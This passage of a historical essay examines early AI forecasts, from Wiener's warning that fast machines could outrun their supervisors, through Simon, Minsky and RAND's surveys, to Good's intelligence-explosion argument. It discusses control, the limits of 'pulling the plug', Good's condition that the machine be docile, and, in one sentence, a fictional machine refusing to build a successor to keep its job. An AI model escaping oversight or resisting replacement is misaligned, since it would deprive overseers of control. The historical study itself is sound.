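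Samuel's better reply was that people need more understanding to teach a machine an intelligent task than to do the task themselves (reported in Burck 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*, *Fortune*). Human understanding would therefore have to improve as machines did, and with it the ability to control the machines. If he was right, R should fall as machines become more capable.

Draughts gives this view little support. Samuel understood his learning program as well as anyone could, and it beat him consistently. He attributed its success to perfect memory, great accuracy and speed, which let it do in a few seconds a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. A year of forty-hour weeks has about 7.5 million seconds, so if the machine does a person's working year of analysis in one second, it is 7.5 million times as fast, not far below the IBM 7090's lead over people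 at multiplication. Samuel did not accept that its advantages made the computer superior, because it used no information or technique that a person could not know. But someone who needs years to repeat the analysis can't check it before the next move, so Samuel's explanation of why he lost supports Wiener on timing. This does no harm in draughts, because the machine makes one move and then waits.

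Samuel did not become more worried as computers got faster. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that computers were a million times faster than the brain, but he still judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He recalled that in 1952 Wiener had seen no great harm in computers, which Wiener thought were far less complex than brains. By 1960 Wiener had an argument for danger that did not depend on machines being as complex as brains. The absence of the disasters Wiener feared over the next two decades is some evidence for Samuel's view, but it could mean either that people had understood their machines in time or that they had not yet given fast machines enough to control.

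### Clarke's two claims

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke took Wiener's argument to a much larger audience in *Profiles Of The Future* (1962). His essay "The Obsolescence of Man" had first appeared in *Playboy* in July 1961. Clarke revised it for later editions, and Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*, reproduces long extracts from the 1999 edition, which includes remarks on microchips and the chess computer Deep Blue alongside the original argument.

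Clarke quoted Wiener at length on originality and on criticism that comes too late. He then summarized Wiener's claim that machines less intelligent than people might escape human control "by sheer speed of operation". The summary is fair, although "escape" suggests intent on the machine's part, and Wiener's factory owner merely finds out too late. Clarke added that he saw every reason to suppose that machines would become much more intelligent than their builders, as well as incomparably faster. Wiener's article contains no such forecast, and Clarke's quotation leaves out its remarks on the brain's advantage at higher levels of logic.

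Clarke's essay uses the figure of a million twice. He first attributes it to people who think that no machine can be more intelligent than its makers. They grant that a computer may be a million times faster, but call this irrelevant because a person with enough time and patience could do the same work. Clarke calls their argument wholly fallacious. Later he writes that electronic cells "already" switch a million times faster than the brain's. He kept revising the essay, so he may have added "already" after 1961, but the claim would not have been far-fetched then. Halacy wrote in 1962 that computer switches worked in billionths of a second, which is more than a million times faster than von Neumann's figure for the nerve cell.

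Clarke argued that this speed could make a machine smaller, not that it made one intelligent. He wrote that speed "can often be traded for size", and that a computer equal in power to a brain need be no bigger than a matchbox if engineers could build with parts not much larger than atoms. The qualification "often" matters when the trade is applied to his own figures. He gave the brain ten billion nerve cells in a tenth of a cubic foot. By the time-sharing arithmetic, ten thousand electronic parts could do the work of all of them. Clarke wrote that engineers in the 1950s could pack up to a hundred thousand components into a cubic foot, so the ten thousand would have fitted into the same space as a human brain. No one could build such a machine, because engineers lacked the memory and the wiring diagram. It would also have used its entire speed advantage to save space, so it would have worked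 no faster than a human brain.

Clarke thought machines might well be more intelligent and more versatile than people "in the very near future", but the essay names no year. He wrote in the book's introduction that he was concerned "with what, not with when". Good's guess of 1978 appeared in the same year as the book. In a later postscript about HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, Clarke wrote that even 1992 had seemed reasonable for such a machine when he was working on the script in the 1960s, but that building one had proved far harder than the enthusiasts imagined.

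### How the public met these speeds

Halacy's popular book of 1962 came closer than Wiener, Samuel or Clarke did to treating speed as what makes a machine superior. He wrote that computers had become more than fifty times better in capacity and speed since 1953, and that people expected another thousandfold jump within two years. With such growth, he wrote, the predictions of dreamers and science-fiction writers began to sound "more and more plausible". The jump had not come by 1964, when the fastest computer, the CDC 6600, was about three times as fast as the previous record holder, IBM's Stretch.

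In his examples of computers at work, the machines' speed advantage over people was also thousands of times smaller than in arithmetic alone. Banking machines did more than an hour of a bookkeeper's work in under thirty seconds, making them at least 120 times faster. A computer at Bell Laboratories finished in 25 minutes a design job that would have taken a person a month. If the month had 170 working hours, the machine was about 400 times faster.

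Halacy wrote that people would always tell the computer what to do, and that in an emergency "we can always pull out the wallplug, can't we?" Wiener would have answered that we may not know in time that there is an emergency. Pulling the plug is also safe only when people can do without whatever the machine was doing. Halacy had himself described SAGE, the American air-defence network, which tracked aircraft, assigned targets and steered interceptor planes and missiles. Operators who unplugged it during an attack would have lost those functions for the rest of the attack.

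Some press coverage missed Wiener's distinction between speed and intelligence. One newspaper clipping reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* has the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil", though his argument applied equally to machines that did not think. Burck gave a better account in *Fortune*, describing a warning from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler that military computers might react too quickly for the people nominally in charge to make any judgement. He found their case one-sided because it assumed that people would take the worst possible course, but he accepted that they had a point and reported that military and computer experts were already studying the problem.

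### Shannon and the wrong kind of machine

Shannon raised another difficulty in the 1961 panel remarks in which he pointed out that nobody knew the brain's circuitry. Computers did long numerical calculations easily, he observed, but did badly at things people do without effort, such as recognising patterns and using judgement. He suspected that efficient machines for such work might have to be a different kind that worked naturally with patterns and vague resemblances instead of performing one operation after another on ten-digit numbers. He was speaking in a lecture series for MIT's centenary, collected in Greenberger (1962), *Computers and the world of the future*.

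His objection explains why the arithmetic ratios were so misleading. Every step of multiplication is specified, so a machine that takes the steps a million times faster gets the right answer a million times sooner. In 1961 nobody could write down the steps by which a person recognises a face in a crowd, so a faster computer had no known procedure to speed up, and would only have produced wrong answers faster if given a bad one.

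But speed could still matter under Shannon's objection, which was about efficiency. He had not ruled out imitating a brain on an ordinary computer, so a very fast serial machine might stand in for the different kind of machine he had in mind, once somebody knew what it should imitate.

### Outrunning supervision and being a better mind

Much of this dispute mixed the claim that a fast machine can outpace the people supervising it with the claim that a fast machine is a better mind. Wiener argued for the first and rejected the second. Samuel rejected both, but he argued mostly about whether a machine has a mind or will of its own. Clarke believed that machines would both outpace people and surpass them in intelligence, but he had borrowed only the argument that they would outpace people.

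Even a stupid machine can act too fast for people to supervise. To be dangerous, it needs a purpose that differs from what its owners want, direct control over something important, and enough speed to do lasting harm before they respond. Without direct control, it poses much less danger. If a computer takes a second to recommend a missile launch and then waits for an officer to decide, the officer still has all the time the situation allows. But the whole system then works at the officer's pace, and in a war that delay may be a strong reason to let the computer act alone.

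Speed can make a machine better at a task, as Samuel's losses to his own draughts program show. It helps when someone has already found a method that works and the main obstacle is the time it takes, but it does not supply the method. A later thought experiment illustrates this limit with the question of whether a dog whose mind ran at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. A machine can also be a better mind without being fast. A program that took a week over each chess move but never lost would be a superb player and easy to supervise.

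One could judge when machines would act too fast for their supervisors to keep up by looking at what people had connected them to, and by 1962 SAGE was already steering interceptors. Predicting when machines would surpass human minds required knowing when somebody would find the missing methods, which measurements of switching speed could not show.

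## Predictions of 1957–1967 that rested on programs, not speed

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon thought they had already found one of the missing methods. Newell and Shaw worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and Simon at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Their program, the Logic Theorist, found proofs in elementary logic. Simon based some of the best-known forecasts of the period on it and a few similar programs, and almost not at all on the speed of computers.

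### How the Logic Theorist found proofs

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), Newell, Shaw and Simon reported running the program on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which performed about 15,000 operations a second. The IBM 7090 could add about fourteen times as fast. They gave the program the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on logic, and set it the first 52 theorems of Chapter 2 in order. It could use each theorem it proved in later proofs. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took one to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45 minutes.

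A proof in this system is a chain of statements, each of which is an axiom, an earlier theorem, or something that follows from previous statements by fixed rules. The rules determine which steps are legal, but they don't show which steps lead to the theorem. A program could try every legal chain, but Newell and colleagues estimated that their main method for doing so would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

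The Logic Theorist was instead a heuristic program, one that uses rules of thumb to search only the promising possibilities. Its most important rule was to work backwards from the statement it had to prove. For "p implies p" (if it is raining, then it is raining), the search included these steps:

1. The program looked for a known theorem that would become "p implies p" after a change of variables. It found none that was similar enough.
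2. It looked for a theorem of the form "A implies B", where B is "p implies p", because a proof of A would then complete the job. It found "p implies (p implies p)". That left it with p to prove, which is hopeless, since p can stand for a false statement as well as a true one.
3. It took a theorem it already had, "p implies (p or p)", and worked out that it now needed only "(p or p) implies p" to complete the chain from p back to p. That was an axiom, so the proof was finished.

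Another rule kept the program from trying every theorem in its memory. The program compared a rough description of each theorem, such as the number of different variables, with the same description of its goal, and attempted a substitution in only about ten per cent of the theorems. If a program could discard nine candidates out of ten at every step of a proof, a three-step search would be a thousand times smaller and a six-step search a million times smaller. On a six-step proof the rule would then help as much as a machine a million times faster, and on longer proofs it would help more.

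The estimate for exhaustive search also suggests that a better program could save more time than a much faster machine. A machine a million times faster than JOHNNIAC would take 53 minutes to do a hundred years of JOHNNIAC's searching, and almost nine hours to do a thousand years of it. JOHNNIAC itself needed a few minutes with the better program.

This comparison somewhat favors the Logic Theorist, because it covers only one exhaustive method and the task of finding a proof from the axioms. Anyone who only wants to know whether a statement in this branch of logic is always true can check every combination of true and false, and three variables have only eight. The program also needed some speed, since JOHNNIAC performed about 40 million operations in 45 minutes, which would take a person more than a year at one per second without a break. But computers had been fast enough for this kind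 of work for years before anyone wrote the program.

The program's performance also depended heavily on which theorems it had in memory. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about 10 seconds with all the earlier theorems available, failed without them, and took 15 minutes when Newell and colleagues gave it just one of them as a hint. Having more theorems could also slow it down. Theorem 2.48 took 45 minutes when the program had all the earlier theorems, but only about 15 when it had the axioms and a single theorem.

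Newell and colleagues offered the program as a description of how people solve problems, and said they were not comparing electrical relays with synapses. They noted that a person could carry out the program by hand, though perhaps much more slowly. *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, traces the program's rules of thumb to the mathematician George Pólya, who taught Newell and wrote about how people find proofs, and to Simon's work on how people make decisions with limited time and information.

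### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. The talk was printed as Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, with a note that Simon had presented it but that the content was a joint product. It made four predictions for the next ten years, which Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, reproduces in full:

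- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The chess prediction became the most famous, and a computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until forty years later. The last prediction is about what psychologists would do, so it could have come true even if machines had become no more capable.

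Simon based the list on recent programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". In the long extracts that Conversable Economist reprints, the only reference to fast hardware is a remark that any large high-speed computer could be programmed to show intuition, insight and learning. Simon treated fast hardware as something programmers already had.

In his main argument, Simon divided problems into two kinds. Well-structured problems can be put into numbers, have a clear goal, and can be solved by a known method in a reasonable time. Operations research had concentrated on these. Ill-structured problems lack at least one of those features. For example, an executive drafting a sick-leave policy needs words rather than numbers, and someone judging a school system has only a vague goal. For most practical problems, Simon said, no step-by-step method is sure to work.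 He claimed that researchers now had the elements of a theory of how people solve such problems, and could program computers to solve them too.

He admitted that successful examples were "still very few". Researchers had described the Logic Theorist most fully. Another program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors to customers' specifications, one played a fair game of draughts, and several could play rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC at the University of Illinois composed music that was interesting, according to a judge Simon trusted.

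Most of these examples are ill-structured in only some of Simon's senses. The Logic Theorist handled symbols instead of numbers and had no practical method that was sure to work, but its goal was clear. A sequence of statements either proves the theorem or does not, just as a chess player has either won or not. The program therefore gave good evidence that rules of thumb could replace exhaustive search when a machine can check whether it has succeeded, but very little evidence about sick-leave policies or schools, where people disagree about what success is.

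Many early researchers thought this gap was small. A later history of the field, quoted by Muehlhauser, describes them as convinced that great chess playing would reveal principles common to all intelligent behaviour. If that were so, a champion chess program would be most of the way to general intelligence. Simon made the general claim later in his talk, saying that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create" and that "in a visible future" they would be able to handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He did not say how many years this would take, so the ten-year limit applies only to the four items on the list.

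The mathematician Richard Bellman, who had introduced dynamic programming, objected in print the following year. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that he called it "irresponsible" to use words like "think", "learn" and "create" about machines without carefully defining them. Simon and Newell replied that they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

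The reply makes the meaning clear but the claim harder to defend. If people count as thinking when they search for a proof, then a program that searches in a similar way can count as thinking too. "Learn" was a stretch for the Logic Theorist. It kept the theorems it had proved, which helped with later ones, but Newell and colleagues wrote that it had only a few learning mechanisms and did not form new concepts. We also usually expect a person who can think to be able to think about more than one subject. Bellman's complaint about words pointed to a real weakness in the forecast, because the same verb covered both a program for one branch of logic and the whole range of human thought.

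### Simon's twenty years, and the jobs people would keep

In 1960 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a prediction of human-level machines by 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, which is about how people and machines would divide the work.

Simon expected the division of work to follow comparative advantage, the principle that each worker should do what they are relatively best at, even if someone else is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or move two tonnes of earth, while a person can process five invoices or move one tonne. The machine is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to move a tonne, it could process 50 invoices. The person could process only five in the time they take to move a tonne. An employer with a limited number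 of machines will therefore put them on the invoices and leave the earthmoving to people.

Simon's list of jobs that people would keep included some manual work, driving earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving with no set procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He thought people would do somewhat less of an organisation's daily work and somewhat more maintenance of the system that did it.

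Muehlhauser concludes that it isn't clear Simon was predicting human-level machines. The context certainly rules out a forecast that nobody would have a job in 1980, but it does less to weaken his claim about what machines could do. Simon began that claim with "Technologically" and the next sentence with "Economically", and comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines can do all of it. But "any work" could mean that somebody could build a machine for each job, which is a weaker claim than a single machine having a person's general ability. On either reading, Simon did not say that machines would design their successors.

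### Minsky: a lifetime, then a generation

Marvin Minsky, another founder of artificial intelligence research, was more cautious about dates. In 1961 he said he was very optimistic about the eventual outcome of work on machines that solve intellectual problems, and that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". He believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time, and his own lifetime lasted another 55 years, until 2016. He also said only that machines "may" surpass people.

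By 1967 he was more confident, and convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that means 1992 to 1997. As evidence he pointed to programs that played games, learned to play them, did mathematics with symbols instead of numbers, and handled sentences in ordinary language. This was Simon's 1957 argument with ten more years of examples, and it had the same gap, because each program worked in its own small area. The claim had also changed, since a machine could cover most areas of intellect without being better than people in any of them.

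In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed a much more dramatic forecast to Minsky, but the quotation is too doubtful to count as his. It predicted that in three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person, which would then educate itself to the level of genius within months, something like Good's intelligence explosion. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article is also unreliable in other ways. Muehlhauser notes that it called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that Shakey, a Stanford robot that had trouble with straight corridors, could travel about the moon for months.

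### An Air Force estimate and a RAND survey

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had moved into computing, was mainly interested in what people and computers could do together. In his 1960 paper "Man-Computer Symbiosis", he proposed that people would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while computers did the routine work. To show that this partnership was worth building, he had to estimate when computers would be able to do all of this work without people.

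For this he cited a group of specialists from several fields who had studied the future needs of the US Air Force. They estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving "of military significance". Licklider took this to leave perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen years to use it. Then he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Counting from 1960 and keeping his five years of development:

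- 5 + 10 years gives 1975
- 5 + 15 years gives 1980
- 5 + 500 years gives 2465

Licklider's estimates of how long the partnership would last ranged from 10 to 500 years, while the latest date in Good's 1959 forecast was only a little over twice as far away as the earliest. A range as wide as Licklider's is hardly a forecast, but his argument did not need a precise one, because even the shortest estimate gave people ten years to use the partnership.

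RAND tried to collect such judgements systematically. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) presents the answers of 82 respondents, about half of them RAND staff or consultants, to questionnaires on six subjects, including automation. The study used the Delphi method, which replaces a meeting with several rounds of written questions. Experts give their estimates separately, then organisers tell them how the group answered and some of the reasons for unusual opinions, and invite them to reconsider. The method is meant to let experts learn from each other without being swayed by a good speaker or a famous name. The study had four rounds, about two months apart.

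Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become "the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then replaced this with an event that was easier to check, a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. At most about one person in a thousand scores that high. The panel's median estimate was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. Before the last round's answers, the organisers explained that "understand" meant only being able to respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990, and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000.

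The range had shrunk from forty years to sixteen, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. The question had become easier, and a machine could do well on IQ tests without being the most significant intelligence on earth, or even being able to run a shop. Each panel also returned an average of only 14 or 15 questionnaires per round, so a quarter of the answers came from three or four people. Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that panel membership had changed between rounds, that even anonymous feedback exerts some social pressure, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons.

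The 1990 date was also only the year by which the typical respondent thought the chances were even. The organisers asked for 90 per cent dates as well, and across the events they compared, these were typically 1.8 times as far away. If the IQ machine followed that pattern, the panel would have been 90 per cent confident of it only by about 2011:

1964 + (26 × 1.8) ≈ 2011

The same panel expected a direct electrical link between a human brain and a computer much later, with a median estimate of 2010 and the middle half of estimates ranging from 1985 to 2600. Licklider had expected people and computers to become partners before machines could think alone. The RAND experts expected intelligent machines first, but the partnership they had in mind required a direct connection to the brain, unlike Licklider's.

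### Who expected machines to improve themselves

Of the forecasters in the table below, only Good predicted that machines would design better machines and so set off an explosion. The others predicted capable machines, in some cases as capable as people or more so. Simon and Newell said that the abilities of machines would increase rapidly, but they expected this to come from research, and the only design program they listed was for electric motors.

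Only Good gave speed as a reason for his forecasts, and it was one of several. For Simon's 1960 forecast, the table lists the argument he had made in 1957.

| Forecaster | Year | Claim | Date given | Stated ground | Self-improving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Chess champion, important theorem, admired music, psychology written as programs | 1967 | Programs | No |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Machines that handle the whole range of human problems | "Visible future" | Programs | No |
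| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, then an explosion | 1972–1989 | Speed, size and cost of parts; brain imitation; programs | Yes |
| Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any work a person can do | 1980 | Programs | No |
| Air Force study group, cited by Licklider | 1960 | Machines that do much military thinking alone | 1980; Licklider's margin runs from 1975 to 2465 | Expert judgement | No |
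| Minsky | 1961 | Machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Programs | No |
| Good | 1962 | A machine with a baby Newton's intelligence, then an explosion | 1978 | Brain imitation and programs; speed might lower the cost | Yes |
| Gordon and Helmer's automation panel | 1964 | A machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990; middle half of answers 1984–2000 | Expert judgement | No |
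| Minsky | 1967 | Few areas of intellect beyond machines | Within a generation | Programs | No |

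## Good's 1965 paper: why a millionfold speed advantage was not enough

Good based the fullest statement of his forecast on two talks, one at a conference on biological communication at the University of California, Los Angeles, in October 1962, and the other at the winter meetings of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in January 1963. He finished a draft that April, amended it slightly in May 1964, and published it in 1965 in the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. He wrote the paper at almost the same time as his 1962 essay, but he no longer guessed 1978. He now expected that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough "by say 1980" to attract large grants, so the machine itself would come after 1980. The only deadline he gave for it was the end of the century.

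The paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Good never fully explained why, though he wrote later in the paper that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He gave no design for the machine and said he would not discuss transistors. Most of the nearly sixty pages are about how brains store memories and meanings, and only one paragraph is about the intelligence explosion.

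### The argument for an explosion

That paragraph contains five steps:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
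5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

These steps include no requirement about arithmetic or the speed of components. A machine would qualify if it designed machines much better than people do, even if it multiplied no faster than a person, and multiplying a billion times faster would not make up for being unable to design anything.

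The third step needs more support than Good gave it. People would have built the first ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer ought to be able to improve on it. But if the machine were already close to some limit, a better designer might only arrive at the same machine sooner or build it for less money. Good assumed that the machine would be far from any such limit.

A machine that could design a successor might still not do so. Good mentioned a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could acquire new equipment and gradually improve itself beyond recognition. His answer covers a machine that objects to being replaced, but not one that has no interest in improvement or whose owners forbid it.

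The condition about docility applies only to the last step. A machine that was not docile could still design better machines, so the explosion could go ahead, but people might then badly need another invention. Good gave no method for making a machine docile. He hoped the machine would explain how to control it, but people would need a reason to trust the machine before they could rely on its explanation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has spent much of his career on this problem. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes Good's paragraph but ends the quotation just before the condition.

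### Bowden's objection and the price of a second Keynes

In August 1962 B. V. Bowden, a physicist who had edited an early British book on computers, said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He considered it fairly probable that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent machine.

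Good's cost estimates show how much depends on that doubling. He allowed $100 billion for imitating every nerve cell of a person, so doubling the cost brings it to $200 billion. For the value of an exceptional mind, he used the economist C. F. Carter's estimate that John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, or $280 billion at the exchange rate of the time. A $200 billion machine would therefore pay for itself even if it were no more useful than Keynes. Bowden was right about a $100 billion machine with the abilities of an average clerk, which would never pay for itself.

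By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more than Keynes, and Good suggested a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. He doubted that anyone would provide more than a thousandth of a Keynes, about $280 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!" That sum is less than a three-hundredth of his estimated cost of imitating a whole person cell by cell, so the builders would need a much cheaper design.

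Good did not say why doubling the cost should be enough. If the extra money went on more artificial nerve cells, it might not have been. He reported in the same paper that a whale has about three times as many nerve cells as a person, and remarked that perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent. If they are not, then having far more cells does not by itself produce ultraintelligence.

Some evidence supports him. Yudkowsky notes that people have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and seem to get much more than four times as much out of their intelligence. But he warns against drawing a simple rule about hardware from this, and brain size correlates only modestly with IQ among people, at about 0.3. This evidence suggests that a large gain for twice the cost is possible, but not that it is "fairly probable".

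### A million times faster, and still far behind

Good was sure that by 1980 large computers would run at a billion pulses a second, which he put at about a million times the brain's rate. But the brain had far more parts. He estimated the cortex at about five billion nerve cells, each with thousands of synapses, and all of these cells can work at once.

He did not write out the arithmetic that follows from his figures. A lead of a million over a brain means that a nerve cell can fire up to a thousand times a second, the same top speed he had assumed in 1959. We can then compare the whole cortex with a machine that does one thing per pulse:

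- 1,000,000,000 pulses ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000 firings a second for each nerve cell
- 5,000,000,000 cells × 1,000 firings = 5 × 10¹² firings a second for the cortex
- 5 × 10¹² firings ÷ 10⁹ pulses = 5,000

The cortex would carry out 5,000 times as many operations as the machine in the same time, even though each of its cells was a million times slower. If each firing acts at a thousand synapses, and each of those effects counts as a separate operation, the ratio rises to five million to one. Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of components working at the same time, as in a brain.

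These ratios are based on every nerve cell firing at top speed. At McCulloch's average of 20 pulses a second, they shrink by a factor of fifty, to 100 and 100,000. If the computer also handled 36 binary digits per pulse, like the IBM 7090, the brain's lead of 100 would fall to less than three. But Good had heard a colleague suggest 300,000 synapses per cell, which at top speed would raise the lead to 1.5 billion. Depending on these assumptions, a serial machine in 1980 would have been either almost fast enough or far too slow.

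Good called his conclusion "fairly probable" and then gave a reason to doubt it. The brain keeps working very well even though nerve cells are unreliable and some die during a person's life, so it must have a good deal of redundancy, with many cells doing work that fewer reliable ones could do. A machine made of reliable parts could leave out the duplicates and might need far fewer operations per second than a brain. Good therefore thought it "just possible" that the machine would not have to be ultraparallel.

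But redundancy would close a gap of 5,000 to one only if the brain used 5,000 firings for every one that a reliable machine needed. If it used a hundred, the machine would still be fifty times too slow. Good also objected that serial machines leave most of their components idle most of the time, which he thought a great waste.

Later in the paper he gave a much wider range for the size of the machine. He guessed that a skilfully designed machine might need a billion components to become ultraintelligent, while a carelessly designed one might need ten trillion, or 10,000 times as many. A billion is only a fifth of his estimate for the number of cells in the cortex, so he did not think a machine needed as many components as the cortex has cells.

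### Learning, recall and meaning

Many parts working at once will not think unless somebody arranges them suitably, and much of Good's paper is about how to arrange them. He assumed that the machine would contain an artificial neural network, a system of many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by learning. To avoid an impossible amount of wiring, he suggested putting a tiny radio transmitter and receiver in each unit. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and learning would improve the tuning.

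Good still wanted people to train the machine like a child, and he now gave a rule for how training could change the network. A connection that helped make a unit fire would have a small chance of strengthening by one step, and one that went unused for a while would have a small chance of weakening by one step. If these chances were too large, the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful. He thought training would be easier if the machine had senses and artificial limbs, because its teachers could then see what it was doing.

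The machine would also have to be fluent in ordinary language, at first so that people could teach it quickly and later so that it could teach them. Alongside the network, Good kept the ordinary computer from his 1959 design and added a large, comparatively slow information store. He expected the computer and the store to add little to the total cost.

Good estimated that nobody can learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and computers could already store that many. Recalling the right one from a few vague clues was much harder, and he thought people were close to magical at it. He argued that nerve cells conduct signals too slowly for the brain to search mainly one memory at a time, so it must search many at once. He compared this to calling out "is there a doctor in the house?", where everyone hears the question at once and only the doctor answers.

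He found some evidence for this in how often people use different words. One explanation of the pattern requires the effort of finding a word to grow with the logarithm of its frequency rank, so that the ten-thousandth most common word takes four times as much effort as the tenth. Going down a list in order of frequency would take a thousand times as much. But a serial machine can find any of 30,000 alphabetized words in fifteen steps by repeatedly halving the list. This only works if the machine already has the word to look up, though, and a person trying to remember a word has only clues to it.

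Good's explanation of recall adapted a theory by the psychologist Donald Hebb. In this theory, a word or idea corresponds to an "assembly", a large set of nerve cells that stay active together for about half a second. Good added smaller "subassemblies" that stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds. When an assembly dies down, its subassemblies remain active and, together with those of other recent assemblies, set off the next one. He used the example of people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Different digits follow 5 in different places, so the reciter cannot work out the next digit from the last one alone, but the last six are enough, because 5 follows 415926. Subassemblies left over from all six could together set off the right assembly.

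Combinations of clues also show why speed would not help much. Suppose a machine has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and needs to know how strongly they are associated. It could go through one entry per pulse, at a billion pulses a second:

| Words in each group | Number of groups | Time to go through them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 450 million | 0.45 seconds |
| 3 | 4.5 trillion | 75 minutes |
| 4 | 34 quadrillion | Just over a year |

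Good calculated the number of pairs, and the rest of the table extends his calculation. He thought the brain could use associations among about six or seven items. He reasoned that each assembly occupies perhaps a thirtieth of the cortex, so six unrelated assemblies would share about seven nerve cells, and seven assemblies would share less than one. A machine would not need to store every group, since most words are unrelated, but it would still have to discover which groups mattered. Good guessed that only a machine with "millions of units capable of parallel operation" could compete with the brain at this. The speed comparison gives a similar number, five million, if each effect at a synapse counts as an operation.

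Good explained meaning as a way to save work. We tend to remember what somebody told us but not the exact words. Suppose there are a hundred ways of stating each fact. A memory that stored every wording separately would take up a hundred times as much space as one that stored only the meaning. The saving on associations is greater. Connecting two facts would take one link in a memory of meanings but 10,000 in a memory of wordings, because each of the hundred versions of one fact would have to be linked to each of the hundred versions of the other.

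Good acknowledged that the hundred was a guess, but the example shows how a better way of storing knowledge could save as much work as a machine 10,000 times faster. He did not think the designers would have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first, because he hoped the network would learn to handle meaning as children do. He considered learning to name things and to talk less remarkable than a baby's existing ability to get to know the world around it. He therefore expected most of the struggle to be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, whereas in 1962 he had named a lizard as the standard.

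### When computers reached a billion pulses a second

Large computers reached a billion clock pulses a second about twenty years after 1980, the date Good had given. These pulses set the pace of a computer's work. The table gives the number per second for some of the fastest machines of their day.

| Year | Computer | Clock pulses per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | 10 million |
| 1969 | CDC 7600 | 36 million |
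| 1976 | Cray-1 | 80 million |
| 1995 | Cray T90 | 450 million |
| 2001 | IBM Regatta | 1.3 billion |

The Cray-1's successor did not appear until 1982, so in 1980 the leading supercomputer was still more than twelve times too slow. Seymour Cray, who had designed the first three machines in the table, nearly reached the required speed in the mid-1990s. Tech Monitor reported that his company was testing prototypes of the Cray-4, which had a clock of exactly a billion pulses a second, and hoped to deliver the first systems in early 1995. The company went bankrupt that March without delivering any. IBM launched the Regatta, a commercial server, in October 2001, a year after personal computers had reached a billion pulses a second. By then the twentieth century, the period Good had allowed for the ultraintelligent machine, was over.

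Clock speeds would have had to rise by about 33 per cent a year to go from 10 million pulses a second in 1964 to a billion in 1980. In *Supercomputers* (2014), the computer designer Gordon Bell calculated that the actual rate for the large machines of the Cray era was about 13 per cent. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would have taken nearly 38 years, until late 2001.

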